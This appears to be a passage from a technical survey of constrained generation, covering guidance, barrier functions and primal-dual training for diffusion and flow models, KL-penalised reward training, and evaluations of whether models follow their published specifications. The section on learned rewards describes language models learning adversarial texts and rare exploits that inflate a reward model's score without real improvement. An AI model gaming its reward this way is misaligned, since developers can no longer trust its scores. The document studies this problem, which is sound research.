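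Constraints helped most when the models sampled at random. On a benchmark of function calls in JSON, the diffusion model Dream-7B without constraints was 63.9% accurate when it always took the most probable tokens, but only 22.3% accurate when it sampled. With constraints, sampling was nearly as accurate as taking the most probable tokens. Asking for the same calls in Python format also reduced Dream-7B's unconstrained accuracy, to 22.4%, which suggests that the model could often choose the right function but not write the call correctly.

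## Enforcing constraints in diffusion and flow models

Diffusion and flow models update a whole sample at every step, so masking the next token cannot control them. Because the sample is mostly noise for much of the process, a constraint on finished images or trajectories has to be turned into a change in how each step updates the noisy sample.

### From noise to data

Suppose that a noisy sample xₜ is a clean sample x₀ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Generation starts at a large σ and ends at zero. The score of the noisy distribution is

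∇ log pₜ(xₜ) = ( E[x₀ | xₜ] − xₜ ) / σ²

The expression in brackets is the vector from the noisy sample to the average of the clean samples that could have produced it. A diffusion network estimates this average, called the denoised estimate, and each step moves the sample part of the way towards it. Many diffusion samplers also add a little new noise at each step, but flow-matching models usually add none.

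When σ is large, very different clean samples could have produced the same noisy one, so their average is blurry. The early steps therefore determine only the rough layout, and later steps fill in the detail.

### Guidance

Guidance pushes each step towards a desired property. By Bayes' rule, the noisy distribution under a condition c is proportional to pₜ(x) · pₜ(c | x). Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

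∇ log pₜ(x | c) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log pₜ(c | x)

The first term on the right is the model's ordinary score. In the second term, pₜ(c | x) is the probability that the clean sample meets the condition, given its noisy version x. It plays the same role as the probability of a valid ending in constrained text generation. If both terms were exact and the steps were very small, the sampler would draw from the posterior, but no method can do this quickly for every diffusion model, as an earlier section explained.

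Classifier guidance estimates the second term with a classifier trained on noisy examples. The estimate can be wrong even if the classifier is good by ordinary standards. One cause is that the share of violations in the classifier's training set may differ from the share in the model's own outputs. *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on this problem.

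For example, suppose that 10% of a model's outputs violate a constraint, but half of the classifier's training examples do. The balanced training set divides the odds of being acceptable by nine, so the classifier gives a 50% chance to a noisy sample whose true chance is 90%. The gradient of log pₜ(c | x) equals the gradient of the log odds times 1 − pₜ(c | x). Dividing the odds by a constant doesn't change the gradient of the log odds, but the other factor rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The push is therefore five times too strong, and samples end up too far inside the acceptable region.

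Classifier-free guidance, the usual method in text-to-image systems, needs no classifier. The developer leaves out the label or prompt for some training examples, so one network learns both the ordinary score s(x) and the conditional score s(x | c). Their difference is an estimate of the second term:

guided score = s(x) + w · ( s(x | c) − s(x) )

A weight w of 1 gives the conditional score. Users often choose a larger weight to make the condition more prominent in the output. The resulting samples generally do not follow the distribution proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)ʷ, although the formula suggests they would. Sampling from that distribution would require averaging p(c | x₀)ʷ over the clean samples x₀ that could have produced each noisy one. Guidance averages p(c | x₀) and then raises the average to the power w, which gives a different result unless w is 1.

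The error is easy to calculate when everything is Gaussian. Suppose the data is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the condition is a reading of 1 from an instrument whose noise has variance 1.

| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution (w = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stated distribution for w = 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Output of a guided sampler with w = 3 | 1 | 0.125 |

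The last row assumes exact scores, no fresh noise and infinitely small steps, so better training would not remove the error. For a strict constraint, p(c | x₀) is 0 or 1, so raising it to a power does not change it. The stated distribution is then the posterior for every w, and any weight other than 1 only adds distortion.

Other methods replace the classifier with a penalty ℓ, a differentiable function that is zero for acceptable outputs and positive for the rest. They evaluate the penalty at the denoised estimate and use its gradient to move the sample toward a lower penalty. This avoids training a classifier, but it evaluates a single average output instead of averaging over the possible outputs. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of the two routes goes through the obstacle. The penalty is then positive even though both routes are safe.

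When no output of the model can meet the condition, there is no posterior to sample from, but a classifier or penalty still has a gradient. Guidance follows that gradient and can move the sample into regions where the network had no training data and its score is unreliable. Less extreme conditions can have a similar effect. Liang and colleagues cite research that attributes this to guidance changing the sample's noise level, so that it no longer matches the level the network was trained to denoise at that step and the network denoises it badly.

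### Training with guidance in place

One remedy is to train the model with the push in place. MBM++, proposed by Liang and colleagues, keeps the pretrained network frozen and computes the gradient of the penalty at its denoised estimate. A small trainable network turns this gradient into an extra input for the frozen network, and MBM++ also subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the output. Training uses the ordinary denoising loss on real examples that satisfy the constraint, so the small network can learn to offset distortions from the push.

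Liang and colleagues tested this on simulated scenes of ten balls bouncing in a box. The balls must not overlap or leave the box. The likelihood column shows a variant of the lower bound on log-likelihood, where higher is better.

| Method | Collisions | Boundary violations | Likelihood measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model alone | 38.12% | 6.29% | −21.7 |
| Diffusion with penalty guidance | 0.00% | 0.00% | −27.1 |
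| Diffusion with MBM++ | 0.01% | 0.03% | −22.8 |
| Flow model alone | 29.17% | 3.80% | −37.3 |
| Flow with penalty guidance | 1.03% | 0.19% | −52.9 |
| Flow with MBM++ | 2.35% | 0.44% | −37.7 |

Guidance removed slightly more violations, but MBM++ preserved much more of the likelihood. Likelihood is an imperfect measure of sample quality, and a second measure did not show the same damage for diffusion. The largest distance from a generated state to the training data was 28.9 for the plain model, 27.7 with guidance and 27.5 with MBM++.

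In the second test, the models predicted three seconds of real traffic at a merging lane. Vehicles left the road in 8.12% of the plain model's predictions, 0.29% of those made with guidance and 0.44% of those made with MBM++. The best of six predictions was on average 0.180 from the true path for MBM++, 0.194 for the plain model and 0.195 for guidance. Guidance and MBM++ both made the predictions somewhat less varied.

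MBM++ does not guarantee zero violations, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Its formulas also require two passes through the large network at each step, one for the denoised estimate and one for the corrected output, so sampling should take roughly twice as long as with the plain model.

*Logic-Guided Vector Fields for Constrained Generative Modeling* (Baheri, 2026) also combines a penalty during training with a push during sampling, but derives the penalty from a logical formula. The condition a·x ≥ b becomes the penalty max(0, b − a·x), and a conjunction of conditions becomes a sum of penalties. During sampling, the push starts after 30% of the path and strengthens towards the end.

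The tests used points in the plane that had to stay on one side of a line, inside a ring, or outside three circular obstacles. The table compares the discrepancy of the plain model with that of the full method. Discrepancy measures how far the outputs are from the target distribution, in thousandths.

| Task | Violations, plain model | With training penalty | With penalty and push | Discrepancy, plain → full method |
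|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2.20% | 2.00% | 0.40% | 0.89 → 0.29 |
| Ring | 5.65% | 3.45% | 1.20% | 1.35 → 0.51 |
| Obstacles | 1.70% | 2.50% | 0.70% | 0.40 → 0.82 |

In a 100-dimensional version of the line task, the full method reduced violations from 14.8% to 0.1%. Baheri reports no run times, but the push needs only the gradient of a simple formula at each step.

The gains from the training penalty are hard to explain. The published algorithm applies the penalty to points on a straight line between a random noise sample and a training example. These points don't depend on the network's weights, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights is zero. Either the code differs from the published algorithm or the gains have another cause, such as variation between runs. The plain model's violation rate on the line task was 2.20% in the main experiment and 0.50% in a later comparison.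 In that comparison, the push alone reduced the rate to 0.10%.

Penalties that are added together can also cancel out. Two of the three obstacles overlap, and when a point lies inside the overlap on the line between their centres, the two penalties push it equally hard in opposite directions. The total push is zero even though the point violates both conditions.

### Projection and constraint layers

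Projection replaces a sample with the nearest point in the acceptable set C. If the sampler does this after every step, including the last, the output always satisfies the constraint. Finding the nearest point is a well-understood problem when C is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in C stays inside C. Otherwise there may be several nearest points, or finding one may be hard.

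A projected distribution differs from the posterior even in a simple case. Suppose 9% of a model's samples fall outside a ball and the developer projects them onto it once, at the end of sampling. Those samples land on the ball's surface, which has no volume and therefore zero probability under the original model. The projected distribution's KL divergence from the original model is therefore infinite, while the posterior's is −ln 0.91, or about 0.09 nats.

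Projecting at every step can distort the samples more, because constraints meant for clean data are rarely appropriate for noisy samples. In 20 dimensions, standard Gaussian noise lies about 4.5 units from the centre, so projecting onto a ball of radius 1 moves almost every initial sample to the surface. Huan and colleagues compared several methods on clusters of points inside such a ball. The distance in the table is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn the output distribution into the target.

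| Method | Inside the ball, 8 dimensions | Distance | Inside the ball, 20 dimensions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow matching | 97.633% | 0.0193 | 90.918% | 0.0087 |
| Projection at each step | 100% | 0.0200 | 100% | 0.0257 |
| Correction of the predicted endpoint | 100% | 0.0284 | 100% | 0.0148 |
| Mirror map | 100% | 0.0217 | 100% | 0.0144 |

Projection did almost no harm in 8 dimensions but tripled the distance in 20. Part of the difference may come from the underlying models, since the projection method used diffusion and the baseline used flow matching. Correcting the predicted endpoint requires a differentiable measure of the violation. The mirror-map method transforms the acceptable set into a space without boundaries, trains the model there and maps the samples back. It requires a convex set and a known invertible transformation.

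A constraint layer corrects samples inside the network's output stage. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues introduced one for tabular data in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024). The user writes linear inequalities between columns, for example that a patient's lowest reading must not exceed the highest. The layer processes the columns in a fixed order and moves each value into the range that the earlier values allow. If a record has a lowest reading of 7 and a highest of 5, the layer raises the highest to 7. In their tests, some standard models violated constraints in more than 95% of records, while the versions with the layer never did. They also report that the layer did not noticeably slow generation. The method relies on working out the allowed ranges from the linear inequalities, which would not be possible for an arbitrary condition.

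### Barrier functions

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, apply the constraint gradually instead of projecting noise onto a set meant for clean data. The user supplies a barrier function h, a differentiable function that is at least zero exactly for the acceptable outputs. The method adds an allowance ε that shrinks during sampling:

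h̃(x, t) = h(x) + ε(t)

ε starts large enough to make h̃ non-negative for the initial noise and reaches zero at the end, where h̃ equals h. The points where h̃ ≥ 0 form a tube that narrows until only the acceptable set remains.

For example, suppose the output is a single number that must be at least 1, so h(x) = x − 1. If the initial noise is −3, then h is −4 and the allowance starts at 4. Over four equal steps the allowance falls to 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the lowest permitted value rises to −2, −1, 0 and 1. If the model's first step would take the sample to −2.5, the method adds 0.5 to reach −2.

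At each step of length Δt, the method requires

h̃ after the step ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h̃ before the step

where α is a positive constant with αΔt ≤ 1. If h̃ is non-negative before the step, it is non-negative afterwards. It is non-negative at the start, so it is non-negative at the end, where it equals h. This proves that the final output is acceptable, whatever the noise and whether or not the set is convex.

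Many corrections could satisfy this inequality, so the method picks the smallest. It does this by solving a quadratic program, which minimises the squared length of the correction subject to linear constraints. It replaces h̃ with a straight-line approximation to make the constraint linear. With one constraint, the correction is zero if the model's step is already acceptable. Otherwise, the correction follows the gradient of h and is just long enough to satisfy the constraint. The sampler draws the random noise before it calculates the correction, which is possible because the whole process is a simulation.

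The theorem assumes that every step satisfies the exact inequality, but the algorithm enforces only its straight-line approximation. Gadginmath and colleagues do not bound the violation that could build up from this difference. In one image experiment, the largest one-step error in the approximation was between 5.8 and 22.7, depending on how ε shrank, while the tolerance on the final image was 0.005. The paper reports no violations in any final sample, so later steps must have corrected these errors, but these experiments do not rule out rare failures.

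The paper also claims to bound the KL divergence of the corrected distribution from the original:

KL ≤ ½ · average of Σ ‖uₖ‖² Δt / g(tₖ)²

Here uₖ is the correction at step k and g is the strength of the fresh noise. A correction of a given size adds less to the bound when the noise is stronger, which is the argument for starting corrections early. But the proof treats each correction as a fixed shift of a Gaussian, although the correction depends on noise that the sampler has already drawn. For a linear constraint, there is a positive chance that the method corrects every step. In that case h̃ shrinks by exactly the factor 1 − αΔt at each step, so the final samples from such runs all lie on one flat surface. The original model gives that surface zero probability, so the true divergence is infinite while the claimed bound is finite. Keeping corrections small is still sensible, but the formula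 does not limit how much they change the distribution.

In the experiments, the method met constraints that the plain models often violated. A diffusion model for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block exceeded a limit on jerky movement 14 times per episode on average. With the barrier, it never exceeded the limit in 100 episodes, and its average reward stayed at 0.92. Generation time rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds. Another test required generated paths of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system, to follow its equations within a small tolerance. Most of the correction happened early in sampling.

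Gadginmath and colleagues forced a diffusion model of bedroom images to include a given picture of a window at a chosen place. They used a separate barrier for each pixel of the window, so the calculation splits into independent problems with three colour values each. It added about 13% to the sampling time, and all the outputs satisfied the constraint. Diversity in the rest of the image fell from 7.35 to about 6.6 on the Vendi score, a measure of how varied a set is, perhaps because the window suits only some rooms.

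Barriers also worked when the image could contain either of two windows. This constraint set is non-convex because a blend of the two windows is unacceptable. The initial noise determined which window appeared. When the task was to darken the lower third of the image, the barrier produced plausible dark furniture, while projection at each step left what looked like a strip of black tape. This comparison is based on a few example images.

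Switching the corrections off for the last 5% of the process did not visibly change the window. Switching them off for the last 30% removed the window's fine detail, and switching them off for the last 60% left only a rough outline. Early corrections were therefore not enough on their own in this test, even though strong noise makes them less disruptive.

The method worked poorly with Stable Diffusion v1.5, which generates a compressed representation that a decoder then turns into an image. The required window came out blurred and discoloured. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder having no exact inverse. But the barrier was defined on the decoded image, so the image would have been acceptable if the exact condition had held. The algorithm must have failed to enforce the condition, perhaps because the decoder cannot produce that exact window or because a linear approximation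 to the decoder is too crude.

### Primal-dual flow matching

All barrier methods need a differentiable h. Huan and colleagues' method needs only a checker that answers yes or no, but it requires training the model. As the first section described, they want outputs to satisfy the constraint with probability at least b while matching the data distribution as closely as possible. When less than a fraction b of the data is acceptable, the ideal solution rescales the density of acceptable and unacceptable outputs separately, keeping relative probabilities within each group the same. For example, if 40% of the data is acceptable and b is 0.9, it multiplies the density of acceptable outputs by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 and that of all others by 0.1/0.6, or one sixth.

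The algorithm approaches this solution with a primal-dual method, in which λ acts as an adjustable penalty on violations. It alternates between two updates. It first trains the model to lower the usual flow-matching loss minus λ times the satisfaction probability. Then it generates samples, measures the share that pass, and raises λ if that share is below b or lowers it if the share is above b.

A yes-or-no checker has no useful gradient, because a small change to an output usually doesn't change the answer. The algorithm therefore trains a second network to predict, from any point on the path, whether the finished output will pass. This prediction is differentiable, so it shows how a change in velocity would affect the chance of passing.

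Huan and colleagues prove that the satisfaction probability eventually reaches at least b minus an error term, which shrinks as the model's velocity gets closer to the ideal one and as the optimisation improves. The theorem assumes smooth velocities, a bounded λ and, in its basic version, exact measurements of the pass rate. It does not give a usable bound for a particular network because the ideal velocity is unknown, so a developer still has to measure the pass rate by sampling.

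The hardest test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time. The checker ran a numerical solver on each generated patch and accepted the patch if the average error was below a tolerance. In one version, all the training data were acceptable. In the other, simulated sensor gaps had degraded the data, and only 39.47% passed a looser tolerance.

| Method | Clean data (target 98%) | Degraded data (target 90%) |
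|---|---|---|
| Plain flow matching | 14.19% | 9.82% |
| Training only on acceptable examples | Not applicable | 33.24% |
| Correction of the predicted endpoint | 6.03% | 0.06% |
| Earlier yes-or-no method (FM-RE) | 43.17% | 46.33% |
| Primal-dual flow matching | 97.74% | 90.48% |

The first row shows how badly a model can fail even when every training example is acceptable. The primal-dual method had a mixed effect on quality. With clean data, it raised the error in one statistical summary of the dynamics from 0.0087 to 0.0107 and lowered the error in another from 0.0453 to 0.0269. On the 20-dimensional ball, it kept 99.755% of samples inside, and its distance from the target distribution was 0.0101, lower than that of any method that kept 100% inside.

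Each round of training on the chaotic system took about 25 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 70 for the earlier method. Generation afterwards takes no longer than with an ordinary flow model. Results on other tasks varied. With a target of 99%, the share of fingerprint images with sufficiently connected ridges rose from 72.74% to 99.28%. The share of stable molecules rose from 32.77% to 48.75%, short of the 60% target. The method also needs some acceptable outputs from the start, because the second network can't learn to predict success from failures alone.

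### What each method needs from the specification

| Method | What the user must supply | Guarantee for the output | Reported or expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | Labelled examples at all noise levels | None | Classifier training and a gradient at each step |
| Penalty guidance | A differentiable penalty | None | A gradient at each step |
| MBM++ | A differentiable penalty and acceptable data | None | Fine-tuning and about two network passes per step |
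| Projection | A way to find the nearest acceptable point, easiest for convex sets | Always acceptable if the projection is exact | Depends on the set |
| Constraint layer | Linear inequalities | Always acceptable | Little extra time |
| Barrier function | A differentiable formula for the acceptable set | Proved for the exact condition, not for the approximation in use | 13% to 34% more sampling time |
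| Primal-dual flow matching | A yes-or-no checker | Pass rate near the target, with an unknown error | Extra training only |

A requirement such as "harmless image" rarely fits any of these. Nobody has a formula for deciding from pixel values whether an image is harmless, and harmless images do not form a convex set, because superimposing two of them can create a harmful scene. The nearest image that a classifier labels harmless may look almost identical to the harmful original.

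A classifier supplies a differentiable score, so Gadginmath and colleagues tried using classifiers, and scores from the image-text model CLIP, as barrier functions. Several of these attempts failed because the classifier gave unsafe images high safety scores. The barrier condition was then already met, so the algorithm made no correction. Even a perfectly enforced barrier would guarantee only a high classifier score, which an unsafe image can also receive.

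Primal-dual training could use a classifier's yes-or-no answers, but harmful images that the classifier wrongly accepts would become more common, just as some faults become more common under conditioning.

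## Training a model to follow a specification

Primal-dual flow matching trains a model to meet a specification. Developers of language models usually use reinforcement learning for the same purpose. The model generates texts, a reward function r scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring texts more likely.

### Reward with a KL penalty

If the average reward were the only objective, the ideal model would produce its highest-scoring text every time, even with a perfect reward function. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. To prevent it, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model π. The trained model q should then maximise

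(average of r(y) over outputs y drawn from q) − β · KL( q ‖ π )

where β sets the price of each nat of divergence.

The best possible q has a simple formula:

π′(y) = π(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / M

Here M is the sum of π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why π′ is the best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log( π′(y)/π(y) ) + β log M. Substituting this into the objective leaves

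β log M − β · KL( q ‖ π′ )

Only the divergence depends on q, as in the proof for exact conditioning, so π′ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of steps an AI agent takes.

In the two-token model from the first section, let the reward be 1 for an output that ends in "ok" and 0 otherwise. Training multiplies the weight of both "ok" outputs by exp(1/β), so "B ok" stays ten times as likely as "A ok", as it does under exact conditioning. The satisfaction probability becomes

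0.099 · exp(1/β) / ( 0.099 · exp(1/β) + 0.901 )

For this to reach 99.9%, exp(1/β) must be 999 × 0.901/0.099, or about 9,092, which means that β must be about 0.11.

| β | Outputs that end in "ok" | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0% | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | 44.8% | 0.41 nats |
| 0.25 | 85.7% | 1.59 nats |
| 0.11 | 99.9% | 2.30 nats |
| Exact conditioning | 100% | 2.31 nats |

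No finite reward can guarantee that the model meets the specification, because exp(r/β) is never zero, so every output the original model could produce keeps some probability. Reducing failures to one in a million would require a β of about 0.062. π′ equals the posterior only if every failure has a reward of minus infinity.

Among distributions with the same satisfaction probability, π′ is also the closest to the original model. In the first section, a developer raised the satisfaction probability to 0.455 by making A and B equally likely, which gave a divergence of 0.51 nats. Reward training with a suitable β could reach the same probability with a divergence of 0.42 nats.

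### Reward training as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π′ as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence in favour of y. In their derivation, β is 1 and the reward is never positive, so exp(r(y)) can serve as a probability. If r(y) is the log probability that the text y is inoffensive, then π′ is the original model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

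Subtracting 1 from every reward in the two-token model leaves π′ unchanged and gives an "ok" output a reward of 0 and a "bad" one −1. The trained model therefore behaves like rejection sampling with a slightly faulty checker, which passes every "ok" output and a fraction exp(−1/β) of the bad ones. At 99.9% satisfaction, that fraction is one in 9,092.

Korbak and colleagues argue that one advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A developer can choose a good target and still approximate it badly. Reward training lowers KL(q ‖ π′), which hardly penalises a model for leaving out part of the target. For example, a model that always produces "B ok" is only 0.10 nats from the exact posterior of the two-token model.

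Khalifa and colleagues saw a severe case of this when they used reward training with a KL penalty to make GPT-2 write very positive text. Among 10,000 samples, one sentence thanking readers for supporting local journalism appeared 4,418 times, and another appeared 3,560 times. The ideal distribution would repeat the first sentence that often only if that sentence already made up a similar share of the original model's positive texts.

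The penalty may also matter less than the theory suggests. Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that, at the same divergence from the original model, an explicit penalty yields a higher measured reward than stopping training early, but no more of what the developer actually wanted.

### Distributional constraints

A reward function that scores one text at a time cannot directly enforce a distributional constraint. Khalifa and colleagues start instead from the required averages of features φ₁, …, φₖ. The closest distribution to the original model with those averages has the following form, exactly or to any desired accuracy:

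p(y) ∝ π(y) · exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y) )

Statisticians call this an exponential family. It has the same form as π′, but the developer specifies the averages and then calculates the weights λ, whereas in reward training the developer chooses β and the average follows from that choice.

Their main example is a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. Let φ be 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise. Raising the share to 50% requires multiplying the weight of every biography of a woman by 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, so λ = ln 12.5 ≈ 2.53. The relative probabilities of any two biographies of women stay the same.

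This shortcut doesn't work with several overlapping features, so the algorithm instead draws a large batch of texts from the original model and gives each one the weight exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λₖφₖ(y)). The weighted averages of the features are an explicit function of the λs, so gradient descent can adjust the λs until the averages are close to the required ones, without drawing new samples.

The resulting formula can only score texts, so a second algorithm trains a language model to imitate it. A generator, at first a copy of the original model, produces texts. The algorithm weights each text by its score under the formula divided by its probability under the generator, and raises the trained model's log probability for that text in proportion to the weight. Whenever the trained model gets closer to the target than the generator, it becomes the new generator. Replacing the generator helps with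 rare features, such as the word "amusing", which appeared in only six of every 100,000 texts from the original model.

This algorithm lowers KL(target ‖ model), the reverse of the divergence used in reward training. By this measure, a model that always produced "B ok" would be infinitely far from the posterior, because it would never produce "A ok". In 17 experiments with sample-wise constraints, Khalifa and colleagues got more varied text and more stable training from this algorithm than from KL-penalised rewards, though the rewards led to slightly more texts that met the constraints.

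The biographies moved towards the required shares without always reaching them.

| Requirement | Feature | Required | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half women | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Only scientists, half women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
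| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| Only sportspeople, half women | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |

Part of the shortfall may come from error in fitting the weights. Khalifa and colleagues stopped fitting once the squared error fell below 0.01, which allows a single share to be off by up to ten percentage points. The rest presumably arises because the language model imitates the target imperfectly.

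The combined requirements are useful because an overall share of 50% would still allow every scientist to be a man. Training can also reduce the number of draws that rejection sampling needs. Getting a scientist's biography takes about 83 draws on average from the original model and 1.3 from the trained one. The accepted texts follow the trained model's distribution, which may differ from the posterior. Accepting each passing text with a probability proportional to π(y)/q(y) would correct this but would require more draws.

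### What a finite set of rewards leaves open

The formula for π′ assumes that every possible text has a reward. A training run scores only the texts the model generates, so its effect on other texts depends on how the network generalises.

When a developer rewards a model for cheerful text, the rewards are, in Bayesian terms, evidence about the world that the text comes from. People in that world might be kinder than the original training data suggested, or the law might restrict what they can write. Stories about strangers helping each other should become more common if people are kinder, but could become rarer if the law restricts writing, because such restrictions suggest a society with little trust. Training can reward both explanations equally, even though they can lead to different behaviour on a new kind of prompt.

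Training also provides no direct signal about failures that never appear in the sampled texts, so any effect on them again depends on generalisation. A training run that scores a million texts, like a test of the same size, will probably contain no example of a failure that occurs once in 100 million texts.

### Learned rewards

For most goals, nobody can write the reward function as a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of texts, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which text people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly, though the score is only a proxy for what people want.

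Human judgements are inconsistent. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which annotators agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons. Most of the annotators in such projects came from the United States or Southeast Asia, so their preferences may not match those of other users. Reward models also give unjustifiably high scores to some texts, called adversarial examples, and a language model can learn to produce these texts during training.

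The KL penalty is supposed to keep the model close to ordinary text, where the reward model is more accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when this works. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of an output and X is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty works depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

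Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so its average is 2. A developer could leave the model almost unchanged but make outputs with a reward above some large t occur with probability 10/t.

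| t | Outputs above t, before | Outputs above t, after | Average reward, after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.082 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.00015 nats |

In the second row, 99,999 of every 100,000 outputs are as useful as before. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the average reward has risen elevenfold without any improvement in the model. With a Gaussian reward, a divergence of 0.00015 nats could raise the average by at most 0.017 standard deviations.

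Heavy tails also make the sum M infinite for every β, so π′ does not exist and the penalised objective has no maximum. The result of training then depends on the algorithm, and Kwa and colleagues think usefulness could still rise in some cases. They expect more trouble when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level, because the model then gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

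A bounded reward, such as 1 for "ok" and 0 for "bad", avoids the problem. But bounding a reward can make it a worse measure of the goal. For example, if a stock-trading system's reward is capped, a large gain and an enormous one can receive the same reward.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. Each of two open reward models scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a version of Llama. The scores looked roughly Gaussian, except for the larger model's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of about 13 nats. Light-tailed rewards are evidence, but not proof, of light-tailed errors, and the search covered only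 a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has light tails and is independent of usefulness, usefulness can grow without limit as β shrinks, provided it has no upper bound. They doubt that the error is independent in practice, because earlier experiments by other researchers found that true quality eventually fell as reward training continued. In their example of dependence, usefulness, V, follows a standard Gaussian and the score has errors only for outputs with V between −1 and 1. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre outputs, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average usefulness back to zero.

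### Specifications in ordinary language

Companies also publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These cover far more than a single feature or reward. The Model Spec, for instance, ranks instructions by authority, so a developer's instruction generally overrides a user's, and neither can override its hard safety rules. It also sets defaults, such as a neutral tone, that users may change.

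A written rule affects a model's weights only after somebody turns it into training examples or scores. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* names two methods. In character training, which Anthropic uses, a model generates answers and ranks them by how well they show a desired trait, and the rankings become training data. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI uses, a model learns to reason about the text of the rules before it answers. If a model grades answers against the rules, the grades are a learned reward and have the weaknesses of any learned reward.

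*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict or leave a case open, annotators and training algorithms have wide discretion over which answer ranks higher. In such cases, the published text does not determine what the model learns.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of current behaviour, and gives reasons why models fall short of it. Training may lag behind a new version of the rules, or accidentally teach something that contradicts them. No training process covers every situation that users create. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere, as in the example of the cheerful texts.

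### Contradictions and compliance

To test whether the written rules are consistent, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to twelve leading models. For example, a question about which household chemicals produce a toxic gas can create a conflict between assuming good intentions and avoiding harm. The researchers found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications, as well as cases where the rules were too coarse to separate better answers from worse ones.

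According to *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), the full paper on these tests, models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often on requests where they disagreed strongly. A developer can therefore look for unclear rules by finding requests that cause strong disagreement, without first deciding which answer is right. But this method would miss a faulty rule that all the models follow in the same way.

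*SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models from six developers complied with their developers' published rules. It used one language model to write test prompts from the rules and others to judge the answers. Anthropic's models followed their rules most closely, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on average. *SpecEval* also checked whether each developer's models, when used as judges, rated the answers from that developer's models as compliant. If they did not, at least one of the judge and the answering model had misapplied the rules.

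OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer tells the model to reply with a single haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three. Only a reply with one haiku complies. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if the median grade was at least 6.

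| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The rise from GPT-4o is far larger than chance would explain, although part of it reflects rules OpenAI wrote after training the older models. The two-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is about the size of the sampling error. The best-scoring model was also the grader and may have favoured its own style of answer.

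These percentages do not estimate the failure rate in use, because Guo and Wolfe did not weight the prompts by how common or important they are, and left out adversarial requests, images and tasks in which the model acts as an agent. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* does test models under adversarial pressure, over several turns. It splits the published documents into 205 separate rules for Anthropic and 197 for OpenAI.

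Outsiders have little evidence of whether a model follows its specification. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* separates evidence about a model's behaviour from evidence about its developer's practices, and finds significant gaps in both.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

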